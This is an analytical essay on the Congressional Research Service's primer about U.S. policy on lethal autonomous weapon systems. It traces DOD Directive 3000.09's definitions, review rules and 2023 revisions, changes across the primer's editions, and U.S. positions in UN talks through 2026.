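# The Congressional Research Service's Defense Primer on U.S. Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems

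## What the primer is and how it explains U.S. policy

The *Defense Primer: U.S. Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* is a two-page briefing on the U.S. military's rules for building and using weapons that can find and attack targets by themselves. The Congressional Research Service (CRS), the nonpartisan research staff of Congress, publishes it for legislators and their aides as number IF11150 in its In Focus series of short papers. Its named author is Kelley Sayler, a CRS specialist in advanced technology and global security. The primer ends with questions that Congress might take up.

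The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2019), the first edition, came out on 27 March 2019. Sayler wrote that lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) generally did not exist yet and that the United States had none in its inventory and was not developing any. Most of the two-page primer covered Pentagon policy. A shorter part covered the UN talks on these weapons, where about 25 countries and 100 nongovernmental organizations wanted a preemptive ban and the U.S. government did not. Sayler asked Congress to consider how far potential adversaries had got, how to balance research against ethics, which outcome the United States should back at the UN, and whether existing reviews and legal standards would be enough if it chose to build such weapons. By 26 March 2026 the primer had reached version 15, the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), which keeps the same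 structure and many of the same sentences.

The policy is set out in Department of Defense (DOD) Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which Deputy Secretary Ashton Carter signed on 21 November 2012. DOD wanted a rule for two reasons. First, its advisers were pressing for more autonomy. The Federation of American Scientists reported at the time that the Defense Science Board had urged the department that summer to use it "more aggressively". Second, automated weapons had already killed people by mistake. *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a U.S. white paper for the UN talks, cited studies of Patriot air-defense batteries that had shot down friendly aircraft. The DOD group that drafted the directive, led by Paul Scharre, reviewed past practice and likely future uses. The directive's stated aim was to reduce failures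 that could lead to "unintended engagements", meaning force against people or objects that operators did not intend to hit.

Carter signed conditions for building these weapons, and many reporters mistook them for a ban. Sayler corrects this near the top of every edition cited here: "U.S. policy does not prohibit the development or employment of LAWS." The directive requires a senior-level review for certain weapons, an extra approval by top DOD officials before formal development and again before fielding, but it does not prohibit any weapon simply for being autonomous. In 2018, the United States told other governments that the directive reflected "a deliberate decision to permit weapons" programmed to make targeting decisions.

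Noah Tan offers a weaker version of this misreading in Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (July 2026). He writes that, on a natural reading of the directive, the military does not currently authorize any offensive, fully autonomous weapon. Officials may not have approved one so far, but the directive's text does not establish this, since a weapon that passed the review would comply. Tan also notes that DOD has never directly denied deploying such a weapon.

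### Three categories and what falls outside them

Sayler sorts weapons by the operator's part in choosing and attacking a target. How advanced the weapon is does not matter.

- An autonomous weapon, or "human out of the loop", can select and engage targets once someone has activated it, with no further intervention by an operator.
- An operator-supervised weapon, or "human on the loop", also selects and engages for itself, but an operator can watch it and stop it.
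- A semi-autonomous weapon, or "human in the loop", engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.

Under the current version of the Department of Defense's directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, determine when to fire and steer itself during the final approach. The operator must still choose which target or group of targets to attack.

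The directive does not apply to cyberspace capabilities, unarmed platforms, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator guides by hand (such as laser- or wire-guided ones), mines, unexploded ordnance, or autonomous systems that are not weapons. DOD still conducts a legal review before buying any weapon on this list, as it does for all weapons.

A wire-guided missile belongs to none of the categories because the gunner steers it to the target through a wire, which makes it a manually guided munition.

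A fire-and-forget missile is semi-autonomous. It guides itself after launch, but towards a target a person has already chosen. The United States gives the Javelin and the Hellfire as examples. If a missile locks on only after launch, the glossary also requires crews to use tactics that maximize the chance that, when the seeker switches on, the only targets in its view are the ones the operator chose. So it seems the same missile would no longer be semi-autonomous if it were fired towards an area where nobody had chosen a target.

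The Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that defends ships against incoming missiles, fires by itself because no human gunner could react fast enough. It is an operator-supervised weapon when an operator is watching and can stop it. The directive exempts such weapons from senior-level review when they defend a crewed ship or a base against sudden or massed attack and target objects, not people.

A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target to dive on. If it picks the target itself, it is autonomous. Tan cites the Israeli Harpy, which has hunted enemy radars since the early 1990s, as a weapon that arguably meets the Pentagon's definition. Whoever launches a Harpy knows that it will attack a radar, but not necessarily which one. "Any radar in this valley" is not a specific target group either, because the 2023 glossary limits that term to a discrete group, such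 as a particular formation of tanks, and excludes general classes of targets.

The Harpy also shows that a weapon's sophistication is a poor guide to its autonomy, since it was designed in the early 1990s and is at the autonomous end. The quadcopters that Ukraine flew against Russian airfields in June 2025 had onboard computer vision and could correct their course after losing the radio link, yet by Tan's account operators picked the final targets on their screens, which makes the drones semi-autonomous. It is harder to establish that newer weapons are autonomous. Tan relies on Ukrainian intelligence and other reports for his account of the Russian V2U, a munition that reportedly finds and attacks targets without an operator. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026), think that nobody has yet fielded a drone that is fully autonomous from start to finish, though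 Russia has come closest with the V2U.

Some weapons are both autonomous and semi-autonomous, because a weapon is autonomous if it *can* select and engage targets without an operator, and semi-autonomous if its users *intend* it to engage only targets an operator has selected. The Altius drones from the U.S. company Anduril fall in between. Tan reports that they can carry out a whole mission alone and that the company advertises an operator "on the loop", but that its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final decision on each strike. Tan concludes that the choice to let a weapon act alone is part of what makes it autonomous. The Department of Defense is a little stricter, because a weapon with any mode in which its users intend it to work autonomously loses the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons, even if crews usually run it with a person approving each shot.

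### Where the primer's terms differ from the directive's

Sayler writes that the directive "defines LAWS" and that it "contrasts" them with supervised weapons. Neither statement matches the glossary. The term that the Department of Defense defines is "autonomous weapon system", with no "lethal" in it, and the directive covers lethal and non-lethal force alike. A system that jammed enemy radars on its own initiative could be an autonomous weapon system without being able to kill anyone. The glossary also places supervised weapons inside the autonomous category: the definition "includes, but is not limited to" weapons that an operator can override. This is no recent change that the primer has failed to catch, since the Department of Defense already counted human-supervised weapons as autonomous ones in 2012. (Sayler's quotation of the definition does lag in one small way, because it keeps the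 word "human" before "operator", which the 2023 text drops.)

Sayler's statement in the March 2019 edition that the United States had no LAWS in its inventory is true only if the term excludes supervised weapons. Seven months earlier, the United States had described the Phalanx, the Aegis ship-defense system and the Patriot as "defensive autonomous weapon systems". The military had autonomous weapons in 2019 under the directive's definition and was using them to shoot down missiles.

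The UN talks use the term LAWS but have not agreed on a definition, as Sayler acknowledges, so she borrowed one. The United States (2017) had argued in those talks that a working definition was unnecessary. Her substitution is common, and Bondar and Mande make it too. It is safest to read the primer's "LAWS" as lethal autonomous weapons that no operator supervises, a narrower category than any the directive defines.

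### Appropriate levels of human judgment

The directive's general standard requires designers to build every covered weapon so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Sayler also corrects news reports, which often say that a human must control the weapon. In the March 2026 edition, she describes the standard as broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon. Someone must determine that its use will be careful and will comply with the law of war, treaties, safety rules and the rules of engagement, but no one has to aim the weapon or approve each shot.

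The August 2018 white paper, which Sayler quotes, gives the fullest defense of this idea. Suppose a commander decides that an enemy headquarters complex is a lawful target and sends in a weapon that can operate only within its boundaries. The United States compares this to shelling the same ground with artillery. The weapon does not need to identify military objectives because the commander has already done so, and the commander remains accountable for the result. The commander can make that judgment well before the attack. In a later submission, the United States (2020) listed several ways of using autonomy, including in weapons that engage specific targets the operator did not know about when activating them.

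The white paper also argues that having control over a weapon is different from exercising judgment. An operator who presses a button by reflex each time the machine recommends a strike has control but exercises "little, if any, judgment". Taking control away can sometimes serve the human better, as with an Air Force system that takes over an aircraft about to fly into the ground and returns control once the danger has passed. This distinction is the strongest part of the paper because it shows that a person who is not thinking at all could satisfy a rule requiring a human to fire the weapon.

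The United States calls "appropriate" a flexible term because no single level of human judgment suits every case. The right level can vary with the weapon, the kind of warfare, the setting, and even between functions of the same weapon. For example, less human involvement may be better for a gun that must hit an incoming missile. The government adds that a fixed international standard could become outdated soon after states agreed on it. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, responded in 2018 that most states had already converged on a different phrase, "meaningful human control".

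Critics object that such a flexible standard constrains very little. It sets no minimum, so it is hard to say which weapon would fail it. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the reissued directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks. The Harvard Human Rights Clinic, which reviewed the text with Human Rights Watch, warned that the directive could make these weapons easier to develop. Tan, who is friendlier to the policy, also finds that the phrase has no formal or agreed definition.

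But the standard is not the directive's only requirement. In *NOTEWORTHY* (2023), a paragraph-by-paragraph annotation of the 2023 text for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Scharre points to a requirement that weapons complete their attacks within a timeframe and geographic area that match the commander's intentions, and otherwise stop or ask an operator. He concludes that DOD cannot field an autonomous weapon without limits in time and space. Scharre led the original drafting, so he is not a neutral judge, but the text does require such limits. However, the commander decides how large the area is and how long the weapon may search for targets there, and the directive sets no maximum for either.

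Outsiders also cannot check how DOD applies the standard. Human Rights Watch quotes a 2019 CRS report as saying that no weapon was known to have gone through senior-level review. It also reports that a DOD official declined to discuss individual weapons when asked about this in January 2023. The limits may strictly constrain DOD's internal decisions, but no public case shows this.

### Do the definitions cover targeting software?

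This policy depends on being able to identify the weapon. The directive is therefore hard to apply to the software militaries now also use to gather sensor feeds, propose targets and assign drones to them. It excludes systems that are not weapon systems, but the definition of "weapon system" is in a separate DOD dictionary.

Bondar and Mande, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, want to settle the matter by defining an autonomous weapon system as any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it sits in a munition or runs as the software that commands one. They argue that because the directive classifies systems by the operator's role rather than by physical form, software that selects a target and orders the strike should meet the definition. They also cite Ukraine, where drones carry out roughly 80 percent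 of strike missions and a single small attack drone can take three to six people to operate. They argue that only software can coordinate that many drones, and that it will soon make the decision to strike as well. A definition that covers only the drone would leave that decision outside DOD's testing and accountability rules. In the same paper, they urge the military to start experimenting with autonomy now, so they are not trying to slow the technology down.

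The directive may already cover more of this than Bondar and Mande allow. Its glossary defines an operator as a person, so if software alone chose a target and sent a drone to hit it, no operator would have selected that target. The drone could then hardly count as semi-autonomous, and the combination of software and drone ought to need review. It is unclear whether officials would examine the software itself or only the drone attached to it. The CSIS wording would close that gap, but Bondar and Mande also say their definition would cover any agent whose actions "can lead to a kill", which is much broader than selecting and engaging targets. Read literally, it could cover a program that only ranks intelligence reports for an analyst, and officials who had to review every such program would have little time left for the dangerous ones.

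Tan would keep the definitions and use the update that the White House ordered in June 2026 to clarify how they apply. He shares part of the CSIS worry. He says it is unclear how the definitions apply to "agentic warfare", Scale AI's term for AI systems that plan and carry out multi-step actions alongside commanders. He also expects autonomy to spread across networks of connected platforms, which would strain any policy built around individual weapons. He asks DOD for guidance on such cases.

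Tan's most useful example concerns the phrase "specific target group", whose new definition Scharre had called the most significant clarification in the 2023 directive. Tan imagines a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a formation of enemy tanks, which a reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. At launch, this is a semi-autonomous attack on a group that a human selected. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones then search the area for single tanks that might have belonged to the formation, it is doubtful that anyone has selected those targets, and unclear whether the commander who approved the original plan would be accountable for a mistake. The directive's rule that a weapon must stop or ask its operator when it cannot finish an attack as intended is a partial answer, but it does not help if the commander intended to destroy those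 tanks wherever they went.

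## How the editions changed and what the 2023 directive altered

Sayler has substantially rewritten the primer's account of the policy only once, after the Pentagon reissued its directive in January 2023. She has changed her statements about U.S. weapons more often, making them more cautious each time. In 2019 she told Congress that the military had no LAWS. By 2026 she said only that officials had not confirmed whether the country was developing or had developed any.

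### What Sayler told Congress about U.S. weapons

| Edition | Does the United States have LAWS? | Has any weapon gone through senior-level review? |
|---|---|---|
| March 2019 (version 1) | It "does not currently have LAWS" | No |
| December 2020 (version 3) | Unchanged | No |
| September 2022 (version 7) | Unchanged | No |
| November 2022 (version 9) | Unchanged | None "is known to have" |
| May 2023 (version 10) | Unchanged | Sentence gone |
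| February 2024 (version 11) | It "is not known to currently have LAWS" | No sentence |
| January 2025 (version 14) | Unchanged from 2024 | No sentence |
| March 2026 (version 15) | Officials "have not publicly confirmed" | No sentence |

In the first edition, Sayler wrote that the United States was not developing LAWS and that "therefore" no weapon had gone through the review. That inference was weak because, as Sayler had just explained, the review also applied to certain semi-autonomous and supervised weapons, so a weapon could have needed it without being LAWS.

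Earlier that month, a Pentagon spokesperson had told Breaking Defense, a trade news site, that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review". The site later pointed out that this could mean either that no proposed weapon had been autonomous and lethal enough to need the review, or that some had and officials had waived it. Sayler's claim that no weapon had gone through the review would be true either way, but her explanation would be wrong if there had been waivers.

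By December 2020 the Congressional Research Service had stopped saying that LAWS "generally do not yet exist" and instead described them as "not yet in widespread development", which allows for some development. Sayler also added that DOD was reportedly writing a handbook to guide leaders through the review. In November 2021 the Congressional Research Service changed whose decisions might compel the United States to build LAWS, from "potential U.S. adversaries" to "U.S. competitors", but left the claim about the inventory unchanged.

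On 12 September 2022, the Congressional Research Service still stated without qualification that no weapon had gone through the review. It first hedged on 14 November, when it wrote that the United States was "not currently known to be developing LAWS" and that no weapon was known to have gone through the review. Human Rights Watch attributes the November wording to a 2019 report because the primer first came out that year. This misdating hides the change, since the 2019 edition did not contain the hedge.

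The Congressional Research Service's first edition on the new directive, published in May 2023, dropped the review sentence and the mention of the handbook. The inventory sentence stayed the same until February 2024, when the agency added "known" there too, and the January 2025 edition kept that wording. The March 2026 sentence covers development as well as possession, and it describes only what officials have said in public, not what the military has.

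### Did the weapons change, or only what CRS could vouch for?

Sayler does not explain these edits in the primer, but the Pentagon's answers became vaguer over the same years. According to Human Rights Watch, the official who declined to discuss individual weapons at a January 2023 briefing told campaigners only that staff were "constantly having conversations" about which ones should go through review. That August, a senior DOD expert told DefenseScoop (2023), another trade news site, "We have started that [3000.09] process", and said the details were "not unclassified".

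The August remark is the best sign that the facts had changed too. If officials had begun to review weapons, the flat 2019 statement was out of date. But the expert may have meant only that staff had started implementing the new procedures. A weapon under review also might not be LAWS in Sayler's narrow sense, because some supervised weapons need the review too.

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell went further in February 2026, during a contract dispute with the AI company Anthropic, saying that the department had no interest in deploying autonomous weapons (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). He must have meant something narrower than the directive's term, which covers the Phalanx, a system the Navy already deploys. His statement also did not rule out developing autonomous weapons. Sayler's sentence a month later, that officials had not publicly confirmed either way, was therefore fair.

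None of this shows that the United States acquired LAWS between 2019 and 2026. The most likely explanation is that DOD stopped giving the assurance it had given in March 2019, so Sayler stopped repeating it. The timing does not fit perfectly, because she first hedged about two months before the January 2023 briefing.

### The January 2023 directive

Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks signed the new version on 25 January 2023. DOD must reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years, and Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon's emerging capabilities policy office, told reporters that this deadline prompted the release. In the accompanying press release, *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'*, officials also cited changes in the department and in the world. The text grew from 15 pages to 24.

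Both versions require developers to check a weapon's hardware and software and then test it under realistic conditions against an adaptive enemy. For weapons that use AI, the Department of Defense added tests of whether the AI is robust and engineers can quickly reprogram it with new data. These rules apply however the military buys the weapon. Once a weapon is in use, the service that owns it must also watch for changes to its design or surroundings that call for more testing. Scharre connects this monitoring to the brittleness of AI, which can fail when conditions change.

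Some of the language became softer. In 2012 the Department of Defense wrote that testing and training would "ensure" that weapons worked as expected; in 2023 it wrote that they would "provide sufficient confidence" of this. Scharre calls this a softer requirement, and Human Rights Watch notes that the new phrase appears six times. Neither mentions that the 2023 section on testing still states its purpose as "to ensure" that weapons function as anticipated. The glossary is more explicit about risk than before, defining minimizing failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission.

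The rules for retesting a weapon after a change are also looser. The 2012 directive required regression tests, which check that new software has not broken old safety features, and fresh tests of every new operating state. The Department of Defense now leaves the methods open and has the director of operational test and evaluation direct the tests of new states. Sayler still writes that any change to the operating state, for example through machine learning, would require retesting, but that sentence dates from 2019 and is now slightly too strong.

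The directive also takes in DOD's five AI Ethical Principles, which the department adopted in February 2020:

- **Responsible:** people exercise appropriate judgment and remain responsible for the AI.
- **Equitable:** the department takes steps to minimize unintended bias.
- **Traceable:** staff understand how the AI works and can audit it.
- **Reliable:** the AI has defined uses, and the department tests it for them.
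- **Governable:** people can detect unintended behavior and shut the system down.

Scharre writes that before 2023 it was unclear how these principles related to the weapons policy. The last principle is the most concrete for a weapon and perhaps the hardest to meet. A munition that has lost its radio link can't receive a shutdown command, so its designers would presumably have to make it stop by itself.

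The 2023 directive also added a one-page flowchart to help officials work out whether a weapon needs the review, and it created the Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group. The group, which includes lawyers, testers, AI specialists and Joint Staff officers, advises the services and prepares cases for the senior reviewers but does not decide them. Horowitz described its job in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) as putting "the paper package together".

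### One munition under the old and new rules

If the Army wanted a munition that could search a valley for an hour and attack any tank it found without human approval, it would need senior-level review under both versions of the directive. The munition would select its own targets and use lethal force, and it would not be used for defense.

The Army could start work without senior approval. Horowitz told reporters that the directive does not cover the science and technology phase, which Breaking Defense describes as lab work, early prototypes and field experiments. The senior review comes before "formal development", a term the 2012 text left undefined. For a major program, the Department of Defense now sets that point at Milestone B, a standard decision point in Pentagon acquisition.

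Under the 2012 rules, three officials had to approve the munition before formal development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for acquisition, technology and logistics, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They had to make sure of five things:

- Commanders could exercise appropriate human judgment.
- The munition would finish its attack in the intended time, or else stop or ask an operator.
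- Its design guarded against failure and hijacking.
- The Army had a plan for testing it.
- Lawyers had completed a preliminary review.

The same three officials had to approve a system again before it was fielded, this time on the basis of test results, training and a full legal review. In 2018 DOD split the office of the under secretary for acquisition in two but did not update the directive to match. In the editions up to November 2022, Sayler therefore wrote that "either" successor could take part.

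Under the 2023 rules, the Army would send its request to the under secretary for policy, and the working group would help prepare the case. Before formal development, the munition would need approval from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs. Before fielding, it would need approval again from the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman, and also from the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment. Sayler has named these officials correctly in the editions since May 2023.

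The reviewers now have more to check. They must verify that the munition will keep to the intended area as well as the intended time, and that its design and planned use account for risks to anything that is not a target, such as a farmer's tractor in that valley. Before fielding, engineers must also show that they can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behavior. If the reviewers refuse approval, the final step in the flowchart is not to develop or field the weapon.

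Suppose the Army later wants the munition to hunt rocket launchers in a town. The 2023 text requires a new review, before development and again before fielding, when changes to the algorithms, mission, environment, targets or expected countermeasures take the weapon outside its earlier approval. Scharre considers this addition particularly consequential. However, the directive does not name anyone to decide whether a change requires a new review. The working group gives advice only when a service or agency asks, so the first decision seems to be the Army's.

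Sayler is less exact about which weapons need review. Her editions since May 2023 say review applies to "covered autonomous and semi-autonomous systems", but the 2023 directive exempts any weapon that its users intend to be only semi-autonomous. Her wording fits the 2012 rules better. Under those, the Department of Defense exempted a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed aircraft only if losing its radio link would not cause it to start choosing its own targets. The Department dropped that condition in 2023, but a drone designed to carry on alone after losing its link would still need review because it would have an autonomous mode.

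### Does a waiver cancel the legal review?

In an emergency the Army could try to have the senior-level review waived, but under both versions only the deputy secretary of defense can grant a waiver. The 2012 text used "and" to join the three reviewers who could request one. The 2023 text uses "or", which Scharre takes to mean that any one of them can now ask alone. The grounds for a waiver also became slightly broader, changing from "urgent military operational need" to "urgent military need".

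The 2012 text allowed waivers with one exception, the requirement for a legal review. Sayler quoted that exception through November 2022 and correctly dropped it in May 2023, since DOD had deleted it. A waiver can now cover every requirement in the directive's section on senior-level review, including the requirement that lawyers finish reviewing the weapon.

But another section of the directive requires the heads of the military departments to ensure that lawyers review any autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon their departments intend to buy or modify, and the waiver does not cover that section. Other Department of Defense directives on acquisition and the law of war also require the review. Department lawyers told the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute that the department's general policy was to review intended weapons purchases for legality.

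The legal review is therefore still required after a waiver. The Army could avoid the senior reviewers' check that the review is complete, and perhaps the Pentagon general counsel's part in it, which the directive ties to weapons submitted for senior approval. Sayler's current sentence on waivers is accurate, but a reader who compares it with the 2022 edition could wrongly conclude that the military may now buy these weapons without a legal review.

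### Was the update only a clarification?

DOD presented the new directive as a clearer version of the old one. Horowitz called the changes "relatively minor clarifications and refinements" and told DefenseScoop that the department wanted to clear up perceptions of confusion about its policy. His description fairly describes the changes to the definitions and to much of the procedure.

Critics replied that a clearer procedure makes the weapons easier to build. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association told Breaking Defense that the update was meant to give program managers "a green light", because they would now know which criteria they had to satisfy. Mary Wareham, founding coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, said it was "not a policy of self-restraint". Their point is compatible with Horowitz's, because a review that nobody knows how to start can delay a weapon without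 making it safer, and removing that obstacle helps the people who want to build it.

The changes to the exemptions are harder to call a clarification. In 2012 a supervised weapon was exempt from the review only if it defended a crewed base or was on board the crewed platform it defended. The 2023 text also exempts weapons elsewhere on a network that protect such bases and platforms, and supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles, provided that they target equipment and not people. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that the word "defending" was "doing a ton of work". He imagined a robot dog that carries supplies, wanders near enemy tanks and opens fire with an autonomous cannon. Its makers would not need senior approval, even though tanks usually have people inside them.

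Breaking Defense also interprets the network exemption as letting a weapon fire after it loses contact with its remote supervisor. The directive does not specify whether a weapon still counts as supervised when the link fails, though it requires designers to give operators the ability to stop a supervised weapon before it does unacceptable damage.

Human Rights Watch raises a weaker objection to the new definition of an unintended engagement. The old definition covered force "resulting in damage to" people or objects that operators did not mean to target, while the new one covers force "against" them. The group fears that the new wording excludes incidental harm to civilians, but both definitions also include unacceptable collateral damage, so the new one still covers that harm.

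The group also objects that DOD removed several uses of the word "control". An official answered that the word had raised questions about how control differs from judgment. The removal changed little of substance in the passages on hijacking, at least, because the new text still requires safeguards against interference by unauthorized people.

Overall, the update made the review stricter for weapons that need it and exempted more weapons from it, and Horowitz's phrase doesn't describe either change well.

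### "A human operator"

When Sayler revised the primer in May 2023, she updated her quotation from the testing rules but not those from the definitions. In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service was therefore still quoting the 2012 phrase "a human operator" in the definitions of both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, although the directive now uses only "an operator".

Dropping "human" from the definition did not change which weapons count as autonomous. The Department of Defense defined an operator as a person in 2012, and still does, so the word was already redundant. Scharre remarks that there is "no need to worry about bots controlling bots". Someone who read the new definition without the glossary might still think that a program supervising a weapon could count as its operator, a mistake that Sayler's outdated quotation prevents by keeping the word "human".

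## The United States in the UN talks, 2014 to 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that bans or restricts weapons considered indiscriminate or needlessly cruel. The meetings were informal until 2017, when a formal Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) took over to examine the technology and its military, ethical and legal aspects. Governments have proposed both political declarations and regulation. Sayler writes in the March 2026 primer that about 30 countries and 165 nongovernmental organizations have called for a preemptive ban, but that the U.S. government "does not currently support a ban".

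Sayler mentions that the CCW works by consensus but doesn't explain how this affects the result. Any one of the 128 parties can block an agreement, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), so the CCW cannot adopt a rule that the United States rejects. The United States used this power in December 2021, when it joined Japan and others in blocking progress towards binding measures at the convention's Sixth Review Conference, The Japan Times (2021) reported. Sayler writes that the outcome "could hold implications for U.S. policy," but these would therefore be mostly indirect. A nonbinding text could shape what allies expect of American weapons, or frustrated governments could write a treaty in another forum, where the United States has no veto.

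### Would these weapons spare civilians?

The United States made its main case against a ban in *Humanitarian Benefits of Emerging Technologies*, a white paper it submitted to the talks in March 2018. Sayler quotes its central claim, that weapons which automatically identify, track, select and engage targets can strike "more accurately and with less risk of collateral damage". For example, an artillery shell lands where the gunner aimed it, even if the army truck there has driven off and a bus has taken its place. A munition that recognizes the truck could follow it, or not strike if the truck has gone.

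Supporters of a ban respond with several objections, which the primer only lists. One is operational risk, the danger that a weapon will do something nobody intended. Sayler's companion briefing, *International Discussions Concerning Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (IF11294), cites Scharre's examples of hacking, enemy manipulation, surprises in the environment and malfunction. People make mistakes too, but a faulty weapon can keep repeating its mistake if the operator cannot step in.

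Another objection is that if a weapon chooses its own target and hits a school, it may be unclear whether the commander, the programmer or the manufacturer is to blame. Governments that oppose a ban reply that the people who deploy a weapon remain accountable for it. This reply is convincing when those people could have foreseen the result, but less so when the weapon behaved in a way its testers had never seen.

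The remaining objections concern two rules of the law of war. Distinction requires attackers to target only combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Accuracy doesn't help with distinction if the weapon has picked the wrong target, and recognizing a radar by its signal is much easier than telling a fighter from a civilian. Proportionality is even harder to judge, because the value of a target depends on the commander's plans, which no sensor can detect. The United States would answer, as in its August 2018 white paper, that the commander makes these judgments before launch. But those judgments hold only while the scene stays roughly as the commander expected.

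The humanitarian argument is a good reason to allow some autonomous weapons, but a weak reason to reject regulation, because a treaty could allow a munition that follows a truck and prohibit one that targets people in a town.

Russia also opposes a ban, arguing that there is no proper legal precedent for banning a whole class of weapons in advance. Supporters of a ban cite the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers, according to the first edition of the companion briefing, the Congressional Research Service's *International Discussions Concerning Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2019). The protocol is a precedent, though blinding lasers are a much narrower class than weapons that select their own targets.

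### Guidelines instead of a treaty

The United States has been willing to agree on principles as long as they were not binding. In 2019 the CCW parties adopted guiding principles. According to Sayler, they agreed that international humanitarian law (the law of war) covers LAWS, that people remain responsible for decisions to use force, and that governments must consider the risk of terrorists acquiring such weapons. The principles do not rule out any particular weapon. The United States also proposed a nonbinding code of conduct.

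In 2022 the United States joined five allies, including Japan and the United Kingdom, in proposing a list of principles and good practices. The following year a slightly larger group put forward draft articles, which looked more like a treaty. But their prohibitions mostly restated existing law, for example by ruling out autonomous weapons designed to attack civilians.

The State Department then went outside the CCW and, on 9 November 2023, issued the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a nonbinding statement about military AI in general. Governments could endorse it individually, so no opponent could veto it. According to the primer, 58 states had endorsed it as of 27 November 2024, less than a third of the UN's members. That count was 16 months old when Sayler published the March 2026 edition.

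### The General Assembly votes

The UN General Assembly decides by majority. Its resolutions on these weapons are not binding, but the recorded votes show each government's position. The United States voted for the first two, both titled *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023 and 2024). It voted against the third, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

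| Date of vote | For | Against | Abstained | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | For |
| 2 December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | For |
| 1 December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Against |

The United States voted yes again in 2024, even though Ukraine, Poland, Romania and the three Baltic states abstained after voting for the first resolution. In 2025 it voted no, along with Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia. China abstained in all three votes.

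The resolution does not seem to have become much more demanding. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), written after the committee vote that November, calls the text "modest". The campaign complained that the text merely encouraged further exchanges, whereas the 2024 resolution had mandated informal consultations, held in May 2025. The 2025 text did ask the CCW parties to finish their work "with a view to future negotiation", which a government opposed to a treaty might dislike. Still, a change in U.S. policy is the more likely explanation.

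The U.S. delegation's explanation of another vote that autumn supports this. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports that the United States also switched from yes to no on a broader resolution about military AI. The delegation objected that it could lead to "a global governance regime" with centralized control over a critical technology. Klare connects this with President Trump's aim of American dominance in AI. The same objection would fit the autonomous weapons resolution, although the delegation was not talking about that one.

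Support elsewhere has held up. The next year's resolution won 163 votes, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, compared with 156 at the committee stage in 2025.

### The GGE's last year

Since 2024 the GGE had had a mandate to agree on "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", as Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* quotes it. Governments were to draft the contents of an agreement without deciding whether it would be legally binding. The mandate ended in 2026, and Reaching Critical Will listed two final sessions, on 2–6 March and from 31 August to 4 September.

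GGE on LAWS's draft, the *Rolling text* (2025), describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. Governments had accepted this description only provisionally, but it is close to the Pentagon directive's definition. In September 2025, 42 states said in a joint statement that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft. By August 2026 the number had risen to over 70, including 66 CCW parties, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026).

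On the last day of the session, Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that, according to a senior diplomat who spoke to Reuters, the U.S. position had hardened over six months. The United States wanted something closer to guidelines, arguing that international humanitarian law already governs autonomous weapons. Russia, India and Turkey took a similar view. U.S. officials also formally approached at least six governments for support on the draft, which one diplomat took as a sign that the United States was still trying to reach consensus.

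The Washington Post later reported that U.S. and Russian diplomats had forced the removal of several safeguards, including a requirement for humans to review targets selected by AI, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), Xinhua's summary of the same report, adds that they also cut requirements for weapons to work predictably and reliably and for users to consider ethics. The diplomats made these cuts on the final day, in a closed meeting with the UN's cameras off. Each country brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the edits. The Post relied on documents and three people familiar with the talks.

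Some of this wording had been left out before. In January, Reaching Critical Will recorded complaints that the draft omitted agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability.

In deleting reliability, the United States was striking from an international text a standard that it applies at home as one of the Pentagon's AI principles. Deleting human review of each target was more consistent with U.S. policy, because the directive doesn't require such review and a weapon that picks its own targets could hardly comply with it.

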